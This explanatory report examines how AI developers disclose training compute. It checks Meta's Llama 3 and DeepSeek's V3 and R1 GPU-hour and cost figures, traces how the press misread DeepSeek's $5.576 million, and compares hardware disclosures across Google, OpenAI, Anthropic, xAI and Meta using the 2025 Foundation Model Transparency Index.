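The shares here are calculated from the report's counts because its published percentages contain an error. The report lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total, but 148 out of 419 is 35%. The error also affects the stated 58.7% share for all GPU problems, and the published column adds up to only 95%.

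The job stopped unexpectedly about every three hours. If all 16,384 GPUs were in use throughout, that is one interruption per 2,100 days of GPU time, and one caused by a GPU per 3,300 days. Meta's cluster had 43 times as many GPUs as BLOOM's, which lost one per 1,300 to 2,700 days of GPU time. Meta's GPUs were therefore probably no less reliable, although the two teams may have counted failures differently.

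The biggest change from OPT was in recovery. OPT's engineers restarted their run by hand at least 35 times on 992 GPUs. The Llama Team needed significant manual work only three times in the 54 days and left the rest to automation. It reported an effective training time, its term for goodput, of more than 90%. The lost time was therefore at most 10% of the 54 days, or about 130 hours, which averages no more than 17 minutes per interruption, including any repeated work.

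In April, while the 405B model was still training, Meta (2024) had given a figure of more than 95%. That figure covered Llama 3 training overall, so it may include the smaller models, which had finished by then, and it doesn't necessarily contradict the later one.

### Why the data helped other engineers

The report gives the number of GPUs and the time period along with the failure counts, so engineers could estimate how often clusters they hadn't built yet would fail. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every 30 minutes, the same interval Erben and colleagues give for that size. Engineers can work out from that interval how often to save checkpoints and how fast restarts must be. The breakdown by cause also helps them decide which spare parts to stock.

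Such projections are uncertain because the Llama 3 cluster was new, and an older one might have fewer faults. According to Meta's June post, two common faults, GPUs that disappear from their server and bad network cables, occur more often early in a server's life.

The team also described problems that engineers rarely see on small clusters. Training speed varied by 1–2% over the day because the GPUs slowed down in the midday heat. Power use across the data center could jump or fall instantly by tens of megawatts when all the GPUs paused for a checkpoint or started up together. A single slow GPU could hold back thousands of others without producing an error. Chu and colleagues later explained that they tracked one down by finding the slowest data-parallel group, then the slowest pipeline stage within it, and so on until they reached a single GPU.

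*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also includes advice for chip designers. In tests on about 2,000 GPUs, splitting each model layer among four GPUs instead of eight made training about 10% faster but took more memory per chip. The paper recommends chips that have more memory and all adjust their speed in the same way. For clusters of 100,000 accelerators or more, it also suggests networks with less capacity in the upper layers, because Meta's researchers judged that equal capacity at every network layer would not be the best use of money or power.

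Others soon used the report. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes the training of an open 65-billion-parameter model. It uses the same headings as Meta's infrastructure section and the same term, "4D parallelism", although its cluster had only 480 GPUs. The Llama Team mentioned an internal tool for predicting whether a configuration would fit in memory, and *Accelerating Large Language Model Training with 4D Parallelism and Memory Consumption Estimator* (2024), which cites the report, addresses the same problem. In *Meta's H100 clusters*, Lockwood reconstructed the full layout from Meta's disclosures, including the 3,072 servers in 1,536 racks. In separate notes on Llama 3.1, he praised the report's account of component reliability.

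### Do the GPU-hours match the MFU?

Meta published enough to estimate the training compute by both methods. The model is dense, meaning that it uses every parameter for every token, so the architecture method is simple:

6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is the team's own total, which suggests that they calculated it the same way. The GPU-hours come from a separate document, the model card. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, which covers all three sizes of the model, lists 30.84 million H100 hours for the 405B. Dividing the compute by what those GPUs could have done at peak speed gives the average utilization:

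3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (30.84 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 35%

"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" reports a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 38–43%. At 400 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, the run would have needed about 26.4 million GPU-hours, but the model card lists 4.4 million more. For the first LLaMA, the listed hours matched those implied by the training speed to within 0.1%, which suggests that they excluded lost time. The larger gap for Llama 3 suggests that Meta counted all the time the GPUs were allocated, including lost time.

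In that case, interruptions are the obvious explanation, since MFU excludes them. If 10% of the time was lost, the 26.4 million hours become 29.3 million, and 1.5 million remain unexplained. If the loss was closer to 5%, as the April figure of 95% suggests, 3.1 million remain unexplained.

Some of the gap may be work the GPUs did that the simple formula leaves out, rather than lost time. With the model's 126 layers and width of 16,384, the formula Google introduced with PaLM adds about 8% for attention at 8,192 tokens. Only half of that attention work is strictly needed, because tokens don't attend to later tokens, and counting just that half adds 4%. Erben and colleagues' difference of 6% falls between the two. Meta's MFU figures probably include attention. At 131,072 tokens, attention adds at least two-thirds to the work per token unless keeping documents separate removes much of it, yet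 the reported speed fell by only 5%. If that speed excluded attention, the GPUs would have run at about 64% of their peak, which isn't believable for this cluster.

The token count is also uncertain. The team trained on about 800 billion tokens in the long-text stage, and one passage describes 15.6 trillion tokens of training at the shorter length, "followed by" that stage. Read literally, the passage means the 800 billion tokens are in addition to the 15.6 trillion, which adds 5% to the compute, not counting any extra compute for attention.

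Together, these factors more than explain the gap, since with 10% downtime, the lower count for attention and the extra tokens at full length, the run would have needed about 33 million GPU-hours, more than Meta reported. The 35% therefore doesn't suggest that either figure is wrong, but nobody outside Meta can tell how much each factor contributed. Meta also gave no MFU for the first 2.87 trillion tokens, 18% of the total, when it used smaller batches.

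The card's figures for the smaller models are harder to explain. Using the approximate 15 trillion tokens it gives, the same calculation yields:

| Model | GPU-hours | Training compute (FLOP) | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1.46 million | 7.2 × 10²³ | 14% |
| 70B | 7.0 million | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 25% |
| 405B | 30.84 million | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 35% |

Attention accounts for a larger share of the computation in small models, but adding it at the higher rate only brings the 8B model to about 18% and the 70B to 29%. Either these models trained much less efficiently or the hours include something besides pretraining. Meta defines the hours as "the total GPU time required for training each model", which could include later fine-tuning. If it does, the 405B model's hours include fine-tuning too.

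### What the report left out

The most troublesome omission is when the run started and ended and how long it took. The report gives only the 54-day period, which some readers took for the whole run. Jordan, in a blog post on distributed training, wrote that Meta trained the model in 54 days. That can't be right, because even without interruptions, 16,384 GPUs at 400 trillion FLOP/s would have completed only about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. The technology site Notebookcheck also gave 54 days as the training time. It attributed all three models' 39.3 million GPU-hours to the 405B alone, which would lower the implied utilization to 27%. It also gave the number of training tokens as 16.55 trillion, a figure the team had predicted from small experiments and did not use.

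Based on the GPU-hours, training would have taken 78 days if all 16,384 GPUs had been allocated from beginning to end. Chu and colleagues say the number of GPUs rose in steps, so training took longer. Meta's announcements narrow the dates a little. Llama 3 was training on the RoCE cluster by March 12, the largest model was still unfinished on April 18, and Meta released it on July 23. The report doesn't say when the cluster grew or how long each configuration ran, so the utilization check has to use a range.

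It also doesn't name the site, beyond placing the cluster in one building. The model card's emissions figures don't help identify it. They come to about 0.41 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of GPU energy for each of the three models, so Meta seems to have applied one factor throughout. That factor combines the data center's overhead with the carbon intensity of its electricity, and a reader can't separate the two.

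Meta gave the rated power of each GPU, 700 watts, but not the cluster's power draw or total energy use. At that rating, the GPUs alone would draw 11.5 megawatts. Epoch AI's allowances for servers and cooling raise the estimate to about 23 megawatts. Meta also reported power swings of tens of megawatts, which would fit that estimate only if nearly the whole cluster stopped or started at once.

Failed runs and experiments are missing as well. According to the Llama Team, the 405B run was stable and needed no corrective intervention. To choose the model's size, the team trained many small models with up to 10²² FLOP each. Even a hundred at that limit would add less than 3% to the final run's compute. But the team also tested data mixtures, methods and configurations, and it published no total for the compute these tests used. Meta had disclosed that the final runs for the first LLaMA accounted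 for only 29% of the energy used in development, but it gave no such figure for Llama 3.

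## December 2024: what the DeepSeek-V3 report disclosed, and how its cost figure was misread

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that the hedge fund High-Flyer spun off in 2023, released its V3 model on December 26, 2024, five months after Meta's largest Llama 3. Its technical report, like Meta's, gives enough numbers to estimate training compute by both methods. DeepSeek also disclosed a training cost of $5.576 million, which Meta's report has no equivalent for, and stated what that figure excluded. Within weeks, many people misread it as the total cost of developing the model.

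### The cluster and its hours

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* quotes DeepSeek's figure of 180,000 GPU-hours for each trillion tokens, or 3.7 days on the whole cluster. Pretraining therefore took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Later stages, including post-training, brought the total to 2.788 million.

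In May 2025, DeepSeek engineers published more about the hardware in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). They reported that each server holds eight H800s, connected by NVLink at 400 gigabytes per second per GPU, counting both directions, compared with 900 for an H100. Each GPU also has its own InfiniBand link to the other servers, at 400 gigabits per second. In one direction, each GPU therefore has 200 gigabytes per second of bandwidth inside the server and 50 outside it, a ratio of four to one, compared with nine to one for H100s with the same InfiniBand links.

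The network's design allowed for 16,384 GPUs, the same number Meta used for Llama 3, but DeepSeek installed just over 2,000. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to "policy and regulatory constraints". They list broken links, crashed servers and silent data corruption among the risks to a long training run, but they give no failure counts, so nobody can compare the cluster's reliability with that of OPT, BLOOM or Llama 3. DeepSeek has since become less open and did not disclose the training hardware for its V4 model.

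### Working around slower links

Tensor parallelism, which Meta ran over NVLink, would have been inefficient on H800s, so DeepSeek avoided it during training. But V3's design created other traffic between GPUs. In 58 of its 61 layers, the model sends each token to eight of 256 subnetworks, called experts, plus one that every token uses. DeepSeek spread the 256 experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so most tokens had to travel to other GPUs and back in each of those layers.

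Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* roughly estimates that sending eight copies of each token's data to its experts, as 16-bit numbers and entirely over InfiniBand, would have taken more than 11 days over the whole run. That covers only the outward trip in the forward pass. With the return trips and the backward pass included, communication alone could have taken longer than the 55 days of training.

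DeepSeek reduced the traffic in two ways. It kept each group of 32 experts on one server and let a token use experts on at most four servers. The token's data crossed InfiniBand once for each server, and NVLink then passed it to the other GPUs there. DeepSeek also sent tokens out as 8-bit numbers, which halved the data, although the results came back in 16-bit form to preserve accuracy. Sending four 8-bit copies instead of eight 16-bit ones would cut Epoch AI's 11 days to just under three.

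A schedule called DualPipe hid much of the remaining delay by having the GPUs calculate while other data was in transit. Zhao and colleagues published measurements showing that pipeline stages still sat idle for about 2 seconds of each 20-second training step. Up to 20 of the processing units on each GPU handled communication instead of the model's arithmetic.

DeepSeek also used 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic. The H800 kept the H100's computing speed for AI work, which is up to twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and 8-bit numbers take up half as much memory. However, rounding errors build up when a chip adds thousands of small products. To limit them, DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale and kept running sums at higher precision. In tests on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, the loss of accuracy compared with 16-bit training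 stayed below 0.25%.

Zhao and colleagues knew of no earlier open model of this size trained with 8-bit numbers. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that leading US labs had been training this way for some time. Both can be true, because those labs rarely publish such details.

### Checking the hours against the speed

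The architecture method gives V3's pretraining compute:

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Dividing by the GPU-hours gives the average speed of each GPU:

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2.664 × 10⁶ × 3,600) ≈ 340 × 10¹² FLOP/s

That is 35% of the chip's 16-bit peak and about 17% of its 8-bit peak. The run mixed the two formats, so the share of the available speed that DeepSeek used lies between these two figures.

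Outside estimates differed even when they used the same GPU-hours. Epoch AI calculated a utilization of 23% because it assumed the slower PCIe version of the H800. Zhao and colleagues later specified the faster SXM version. A commenter on artemium's *Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, instead estimated compute from the hours, assuming 40% utilization of an 8-bit peak of 1,400 trillion FLOP/s. This gives about 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 1.7 times the result of the architecture method.

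Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek give two MFU figures, 38.9% and 43.7% of the 16-bit peak, both higher than 35%. The difference comes from attention. The simple formula counts 222 billion FLOP per token, while they count about 250 billion for sequences of 4,096 tokens. Using their count raises 35% to 39%, which matches the lower figure. The higher figure also counts the half of the attention computation that isn't needed, about 30 billion FLOP per token. That is close to the 28 billion difference between 222 and 250 billion, so attention seems to account for all of it. The same run took 3.3, 3.7 or 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, depending on the convention.

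The 2025 paper also helps clarify whether the GPU-hours include lost time, which the original report leaves open. Zhao and colleagues report a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days and 2.667 million GPU-hours, within about 0.1% of the reported total. But the daily rate appears to be the time for one step, 19.926 seconds, scaled up to 24 hours without any stoppages. On that assumption, each step contains almost exactly 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

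So either DeepSeek calculated the hours from the speed, as Meta may have done for the first LLaMA, or its cluster lost almost no time. Dividing compute by GPU-hours gives 35% for both DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3, but this doesn't mean that the two clusters ran equally well. Meta's hours probably include lost time, and its training didn't benefit from the higher speed of 8-bit arithmetic.

These checks all use numbers from DeepSeek. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) provides a partly independent check, starting from general formulas for how much compute a model needs. It predicts 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, about 10% below the reported total. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek was underreporting and, given the modest utilization, was more puzzled that the run had cost so much than that it had cost so little. This agreement makes the reported hours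 for the final run believable, but it doesn't show how many other runs came before it.

### What the $5.576 million covers

The cost figure is the total GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price:

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

DeepSeek used its own cluster, so nobody actually paid the report's cost figure. The figure is also proportional to the assumed price per GPU-hour. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* estimates $2.9 million for V3, about half as much, mostly because its implied price is about $1.16 per GPU-hour.

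Owning the cluster costs far more than renting it for two months. Interconnects uses a market price of $30,000 for an H100, and at that price 2,048 GPUs would cost about $61 million. In a comparison of network designs, Zhao and colleagues estimated that a network connecting 2,048 GPUs would cost $9 million, which is more than the supposed cost of training the model.

According to the V3 report, the $5.576 million excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". Ablation experiments remove or change one part of a model to see how much it matters. The price per GPU-hour doesn't cover researchers' salaries either. Interconnects adds that the figure omits an early version of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, which generated some of V3's training data.

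Developers rarely publish enough to show how much work a figure like this omits, but *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model, gives some examples. It cites DeepSeek's $5.576 million as typical of how developers report costs, gives a comparable figure of $2.75 million for its own model, and then lists work that pretraining hours leave out. To choose the learning rate for fine-tuning, the team ran four versions in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. That is about 37,000 GPU-hours, or $74,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, and an account of the final model alone would omit three of the four versions. Evaluating and merging the results took another 12 hours. A later stage of tuning needed less time per run but took several days because the cluster was unstable.

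Interconnects guessed that pretraining experiments for V3 used two to four times the reported compute. That would be roughly 5 million to 11 million GPU-hours, or $11 million to $21 million at DeepSeek's price per GPU-hour. The guess rests on the common practice of testing ideas on thousands of small models before committing to a large one. It implies that the final run took 20–33% of the project's total compute, which is in line with earlier disclosures such as Meta's figure of 29% for the first LLaMA, measured in energy.

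### How people read the figure in January 2025

The first reactions were mostly accurate. On the day of the release, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that it was now possible to train a frontier-class model for less than $6 million. He quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said V3 used about 11 times less compute than Llama 3 405B, based on 2.8 million GPU-hours against 30.8 million. The comparison is fair because both figures cover only the finished model's training and exclude earlier experiments. The architecture method gives nearly the same ratio, 11.5. At $2 per GPU-hour, Llama 3 405B would have cost $62 million.

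The confusion spread after DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem before answering, and DeepSeek built it on V3. DeepSeek's app became very popular, and journalists looking for R1's training cost found the figure for V3. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim* connects a record one-day loss of $600 billion in Nvidia's market value to the belief that DeepSeek had trained R1 with far fewer resources than usual. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) attributes the fall in technology stocks to a "perceived cost reduction" and to R1's low prices for users.

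Investors were in effect comparing one run's rental price with the budgets of whole companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered a better comparison when he put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's", a remark readers noted in the comments on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He didn't say what that covered. If he meant the final training, V3 was several times cheaper to train than a leading US model, which is impressive but far short of the hundredfold or thousandfold gap the headlines suggested.

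Critics of the figure often blamed DeepSeek for the misreading. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Bank of America called the claim "misleading" because it omitted research, experiments, architectures, algorithms and data. DeepSeek's report had listed nearly the same items as exclusions. Interconnects had written that "the cited numbers are not yet true", but later added a note that this referred mostly to the public reaction, since DeepSeek had been explicit. Calling the number false, as some did, was also a mistake, because the evidence suggests it is correct for the narrow set of costs it covers.

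### Estimates of DeepSeek's total hardware

The most widely quoted counter-estimate came from Patel and colleagues on January 31. They believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, a generation that includes the H100 and its versions for the Chinese market. They counted about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, along with orders for many more H20s, a weaker model that was still legal to sell to China. DeepSeek used these chips for research and serving customers as well as training, and shared them with High-Flyer, which had bought 10,000 A100s in 2021.

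From this they estimated that the companies had spent well over $500 million on GPUs. They put total server investment at about $1.6 billion and the servers' operating costs at $944 million, without stating the period. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Debates*, a summary of the same analysis, gives the server investment as $1.3 billion. For details, they referred readers to SemiAnalysis's model of the accelerator market. The counts are informed judgements by people who follow chip sales closely, and DeepSeek has published nothing that would confirm or refute them.

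Other estimates of the fleet were lower or used a different unit. Interconnects cites a range of 20,000 to 50,000 "A100 equivalents" and attributes the upper end to Patel, but Patel and colleagues wrote of 50,000 Hopper GPUs and warned that these weren't the same as 50,000 H100s. At equal efficiency, an H100 does the work of about three A100s, so treating these units as interchangeable could cause an error of about a factor of three.

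Interconnects also estimated that running the company costs closer to $500 million a year. It based this on computing costs, which it put at hundreds of millions of dollars a year at least, and on the size of the team, since the V3 paper lists 139 technical authors. It said it knew little about the cost of doing business in China.

These numbers don't contradict the V3 report. Running 20,000 GPUs for a year gives 175 million GPU-hours, and V3's training would account for less than 2% of them. A company could own that many chips and still train one model for the price DeepSeek stated. But some readers then made the opposite mistake of counting the full price of DeepSeek's servers as the cost of training one model. TechSpot, for example, contrasted the $5.576 million with "true costs" of $1.6 billion.

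### R1 and the $294,000

DeepSeek's original R1 paper gave no training cost. Patel and colleagues suspected that the company had left it out because the number would reveal more GPUs than its public story allowed. In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, with the cost in its supplementary information. An expanded edition of the original paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), has the same kind of breakdown, again at $2 per GPU-hour:

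- R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first studying example answers, took 101,000 GPU-hours, or $202,000.
- Creating the data for fine-tuning took 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000.
- R1 itself took 41,000 GPU-hours, or $82,000.

The total is 147,000 GPU-hours and $294,000. These hours can be checked against the cluster's size. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and about 80 hours on R1, which gives the first and third figures almost exactly. The paper also describes the 80 hours as "about 4 days", which would be nearer 96 hours and 49,000 GPU-hours.

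The $294,000 figure for training R1 excludes the cost of pretraining V3, its base model, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* and The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* both point out. DeepSeek also used A100s for trials with a 30-billion-parameter model but didn't list the hours. Adding V3's published training cost brings the total for R1 to $5.87 million, which still excludes the earlier research.

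Some coverage repeated January's mistake with a smaller number. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* compares the figure with a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* contrasts it with Amodei's forecast that building a new model could one day cost more than $100 billion. Both compare the cost of adapting an existing model with the cost of making one from scratch. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* pairs the full $294,000 with 80 hours on 512 chips, but those hours account for only $82,000 of it.

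| Figure | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $5.576 million | DeepSeek | V3's pretraining and later training stages, at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour |
| $294,000 | DeepSeek | R1-Zero, R1 and the creation of fine-tuning data, at the same price |
| $11–21 million | Calculated from Interconnects' guess | Pretraining experiments for V3, at the same price |
| About $500 million a year | Interconnects | Running DeepSeek, including staff and computing |
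| Over $500 million | Patel and colleagues | GPUs bought over the company's history |
| About $1.6 billion | Patel and colleagues | All servers, including those shared with High-Flyer |
| $944 million | Patel and colleagues | Operating those servers, over an unstated period |

The R1 disclosure is also evidence against the suspicion that DeepSeek had been hiding a larger fleet of GPUs. The runs it lists used only 512 GPUs, a quarter of the cluster DeepSeek had already described for V3, although unlisted experiments could have used more.

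Epoch AI had estimated that R1's additional training cost about $1 million, more than three times the published figure. It warned that the most uncertain input was the number of answers generated in each training step, which it assumed to be about 65,000 (64 answers to each of 1,024 questions). DeepSeek later revealed that when it applied the R1-Zero method to a smaller model, it generated only 512 answers per step (16 answers to each of 32 questions). If R1-Zero's own steps were of similar size, Epoch AI overestimated the computation about a hundredfold. In that case, its cost estimate was within a small factor of the correct one only because it also greatly overestimated how efficiently the GPUs would run.

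## 2025 and 2026: what OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta publish

By the end of 2024, Meta and DeepSeek had each described a training cluster in enough detail for outsiders to check the numbers. Since then, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta itself have disclosed much less about their flagship models. The best common comparison is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each fact adequately disclosed. Nine of the indicators concern compute. None of the five developers earned the point for stating both the type and the number of chips that trained its model.

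The Index covers the flagship models of May 2025, which for these five companies were o3, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4, Grok 3 and Llama 4. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes the answers behind each score.

### Google: the Gemini 2.5 report

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) has about a page on training infrastructure. Gemini 2.5 belongs to the first family of models Google trained on its TPU v5p chips. The run used several pods of 8,960 chips each, in more than one data center. The pods processed different data at the same time and combined their results at each training step.

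Several pods means at least two, or 17,920 chips, but the report gives no maximum. Google quotes this passage to answer the hardware question in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*. The Index's researchers did not award the point because the passage omits the number of TPUs.

Google Cloud rents out the same chip and lists its peak speed as 459 trillion FLOP/s. At an assumed MFU of 40%, two pods would perform about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP a day. Without the number of pods or days, an outsider can't calculate the total training compute from that. The architecture method doesn't work either, because Gemini 2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model and Google gives neither its size nor the amount of training data.

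According to Google Cloud's documentation, the chips in a pod form a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, and each chip can exchange 1,200 gigabytes per second with its neighbors, counting both directions. Each chip's share of the data center network is only 50 gigabits per second. If that figure counts one direction, the links inside the pod are nearly 100 times as fast, so it makes sense to keep the most frequent exchanges there. These specifications are for paying customers, and Google may have connected its own pods differently for Gemini.

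The report discloses more about failures. Hardware faults interrupted the run several times an hour. Google's new software dropped the affected "slice" of chips and resumed training within tens of seconds, at about 97% of normal speed, until the slice recovered. Without it, Google would have had to wait ten minutes or more after each fault for healthy machines. At three faults an hour, ten-minute waits would have left the cluster idle half the time, compared with 2.5% of the time for 30-second pauses.

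These numbers don't give a reliable count of the chips in the cluster. If speed falls in proportion to the chips lost, each slice held about 3% of them, which implies roughly 33 slices, but Google didn't give the size of a slice. The failure rate seems to point to a very large cluster, since Erben and colleagues expect a failure about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. However, that projection is based on Nvidia chips. TPUs may fail more or less often, and Google may count smaller faults as interruptions than Meta did.

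Google also changed how it handles silent data corruption. On earlier large runs, engineers could take many hours to find the faulty machine, and then had to repeat every step it might have corrupted. For Gemini 2.5, the software immediately repeated any step with suspicious readings and compared checksums, which are short summaries of each chip's results, to locate the fault. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real corruption, or about one in every 6,700 steps overall. In 2023, Google had expected such errors to affect Gemini Ultra every week or two. The two rates can't be compared because Google didn't say how long a Gemini 2.5 step took.

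Google reports that the TPUs spent 93.4% of the time computing. It attributes about half of the rest to reconfiguring after failures and half to rare cases in which reconfiguring didn't work. About 4.5% of the computed steps were repeats or rollbacks made to debug the model, so the TPUs spent about 89% of the time (0.934 × 0.955) on steps that were kept. Google had reported a goodput of 97% for Gemini Ultra. The 97% may not count rollbacks for debugging, so the 89% doesn't necessarily mean that the newer cluster ran worse.

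The 93.4% figure is a share of time, not model FLOPs utilization (MFU). Using it in the hardware formula would give more than twice the compute estimated with a typical MFU of 40%.

### Google: Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Four months later, Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) has one sentence about the hardware used to train it: "Gemini 3 Pro was trained using Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs)." The rest of the paragraph is about TPUs in general, and says, for example, that they have a lot of fast memory and that training "can be distributed across multiple TPU devices". The card doesn't give the chip generation, the number of chips, their location or the length of training. It does name the software, JAX and Pathways, which Google had already used for earlier models.

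The card's introduction says the card has "more essential information" than earlier Gemini cards, and lists training data, distribution and intended uses, but not hardware.

Google DeepMind used the same general wording for this passage in the earlier Gemini 2.5 Flash card, but readers of that card could also turn to the technical report. In the Gemini 3 Pro card, the citations on architecture link to the reference list of the Gemini 2.5 report, which suggests that Google had no newer report to link to. The loss of detail therefore seems to come from the lack of a new report, since the model card was never a good source on hardware.

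Later cards often refer readers to other cards. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) stated that it had trained the robotics model Gemini Robotics ER 2 on TPUs, and referred readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for details. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for architecture and training data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* repeats the Gemini 3 Pro card's sentence about TPUs, changing only the model's name.

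For Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, Google published a model card and a long safety document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The report's contents list shows about a page on model training, inside a chapter on safety mitigations, and far longer sections on misuse, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. On October 28, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) announced Carbon as Google's strongest model, with an emphasis on cybersecurity and long tasks. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, which has entries up to November 5, lists Argon but not Carbon.

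### OpenAI

OpenAI submitted its own answers to the Index for o3, a reasoning model. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists training duration, hardware, compute provider, energy, carbon, water and the division of compute between teams as "Not disclosed". OpenAI earned none of the nine compute points.

The refusal to name a provider is notable because the name is the easiest of the nine facts to give, and OpenAI used to give it. The GPT-3 paper named Microsoft and the type of GPU.

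OpenAI made one statement about compute, in answer to a question about the stages of training. It quoted its o3 release post, which describes "an additional order of magnitude" in training compute for reinforcement learning. Like the charts in the GPT-4 report, this figure is only relative to an amount that OpenAI never published. The Index's researchers gave no point for the answer.

OpenAI documents its newer models in system cards, which focus on safety tests. In the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, OpenAI reports how often the model complied with OpenAI's policies during long simulated conversations. System cards could also include hardware details. OpenAI stated in its documentation for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, that training took 2.1 million H100-hours.

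### Anthropic

Anthropic didn't submit answers, so the Index's team drafted its report from public documents. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives the same one-sentence explanation for eight of the nine compute indicators, including the type and number of chips, the duration and the energy used. It says the information is proprietary and that Anthropic withholds it to protect its competitive advantage and intellectual property.

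The ninth indicator covers who provided the compute. The entry quotes an announcement that Anthropic had chosen Google Cloud and another that Amazon had become its "primary training partner". According to the second, Anthropic would use Amazon's Trainium chips for its largest models. The researchers withheld the point because neither announcement establishes which provider's hardware trained Claude Opus 4, and the entry calls the split between providers confidential. The Claude 3 card of March 2024 did name Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as the hardware sources for that family.

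Anthropic has since written much more about its models. Willison noted that the Claude 4 system card runs to 120 pages, nearly three times the length of the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but he found its description of the training data vague, as he had expected. In December 2026, Anthropic published a bound on compute.

### xAI and Meta

xAI tied with the image company Midjourney for the lowest score in the 2025 Index, 14 out of 100. It didn't submit answers either. On compute, Wan and colleagues gave Grok 3 one point of nine. Their published results show what it was for. Exactly nine companies scored anything on compute, and exactly nine disclosed their provider, so every company with a point must have earned the one for naming the provider. With only one point, xAI can't have met the standard for any of the other eight indicators, such as chip count, duration or total compute.

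Meta earned two compute points for Llama 4. By the same reasoning, one was for the provider. The other was almost certainly for carbon emissions, because Wan and colleagues quote the Llama 4 model card's figure of 1,999 tons of CO₂ equivalent for training. Among the large US technology companies in the Index, only Meta gave any environmental figure for training its model.

The emissions alone allow a rough estimate of the GPU-hours. Meta's figures for the three Llama 3.1 models work out to about 0.41 tonnes per megawatt-hour of GPU energy. If Meta used the same factor here, and the chips were H100s rated at 700 watts, 1,999 tons corresponds to about 7 million GPU-hours, less than a fifth of the 39.3 million for the Llama 3.1 models combined. Meta could have changed the factor between releases, which would change the estimate. The estimate also doesn't indicate the size of the cluster, since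 7 million GPU-hours could be 10,000 GPUs for a month or 30,000 for ten days.

This is much less than the Llama 3 report disclosed. Meta's total score in the Index fell by 29 points in a year, to about half its previous level.

### Announcements about data centers

Companies say a good deal about their chips outside these documents, but much of it isn't about any particular model. The Index gives a developer no point for disclosing the hardware it generally uses without specifying what it used for the model in question, or for naming the hardware without the amount.

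In an announcement reposted by howieserious, Anthropic wrote that it trains and runs Claude on Trainium chips, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and matches each workload to the chips that suit it best. "Claude" here means the whole family of models, and the sentence covers both training and serving customers, so it doesn't identify the chips used to train any particular model. Anthropic could have trained one model entirely on TPUs and another entirely on Trainium.

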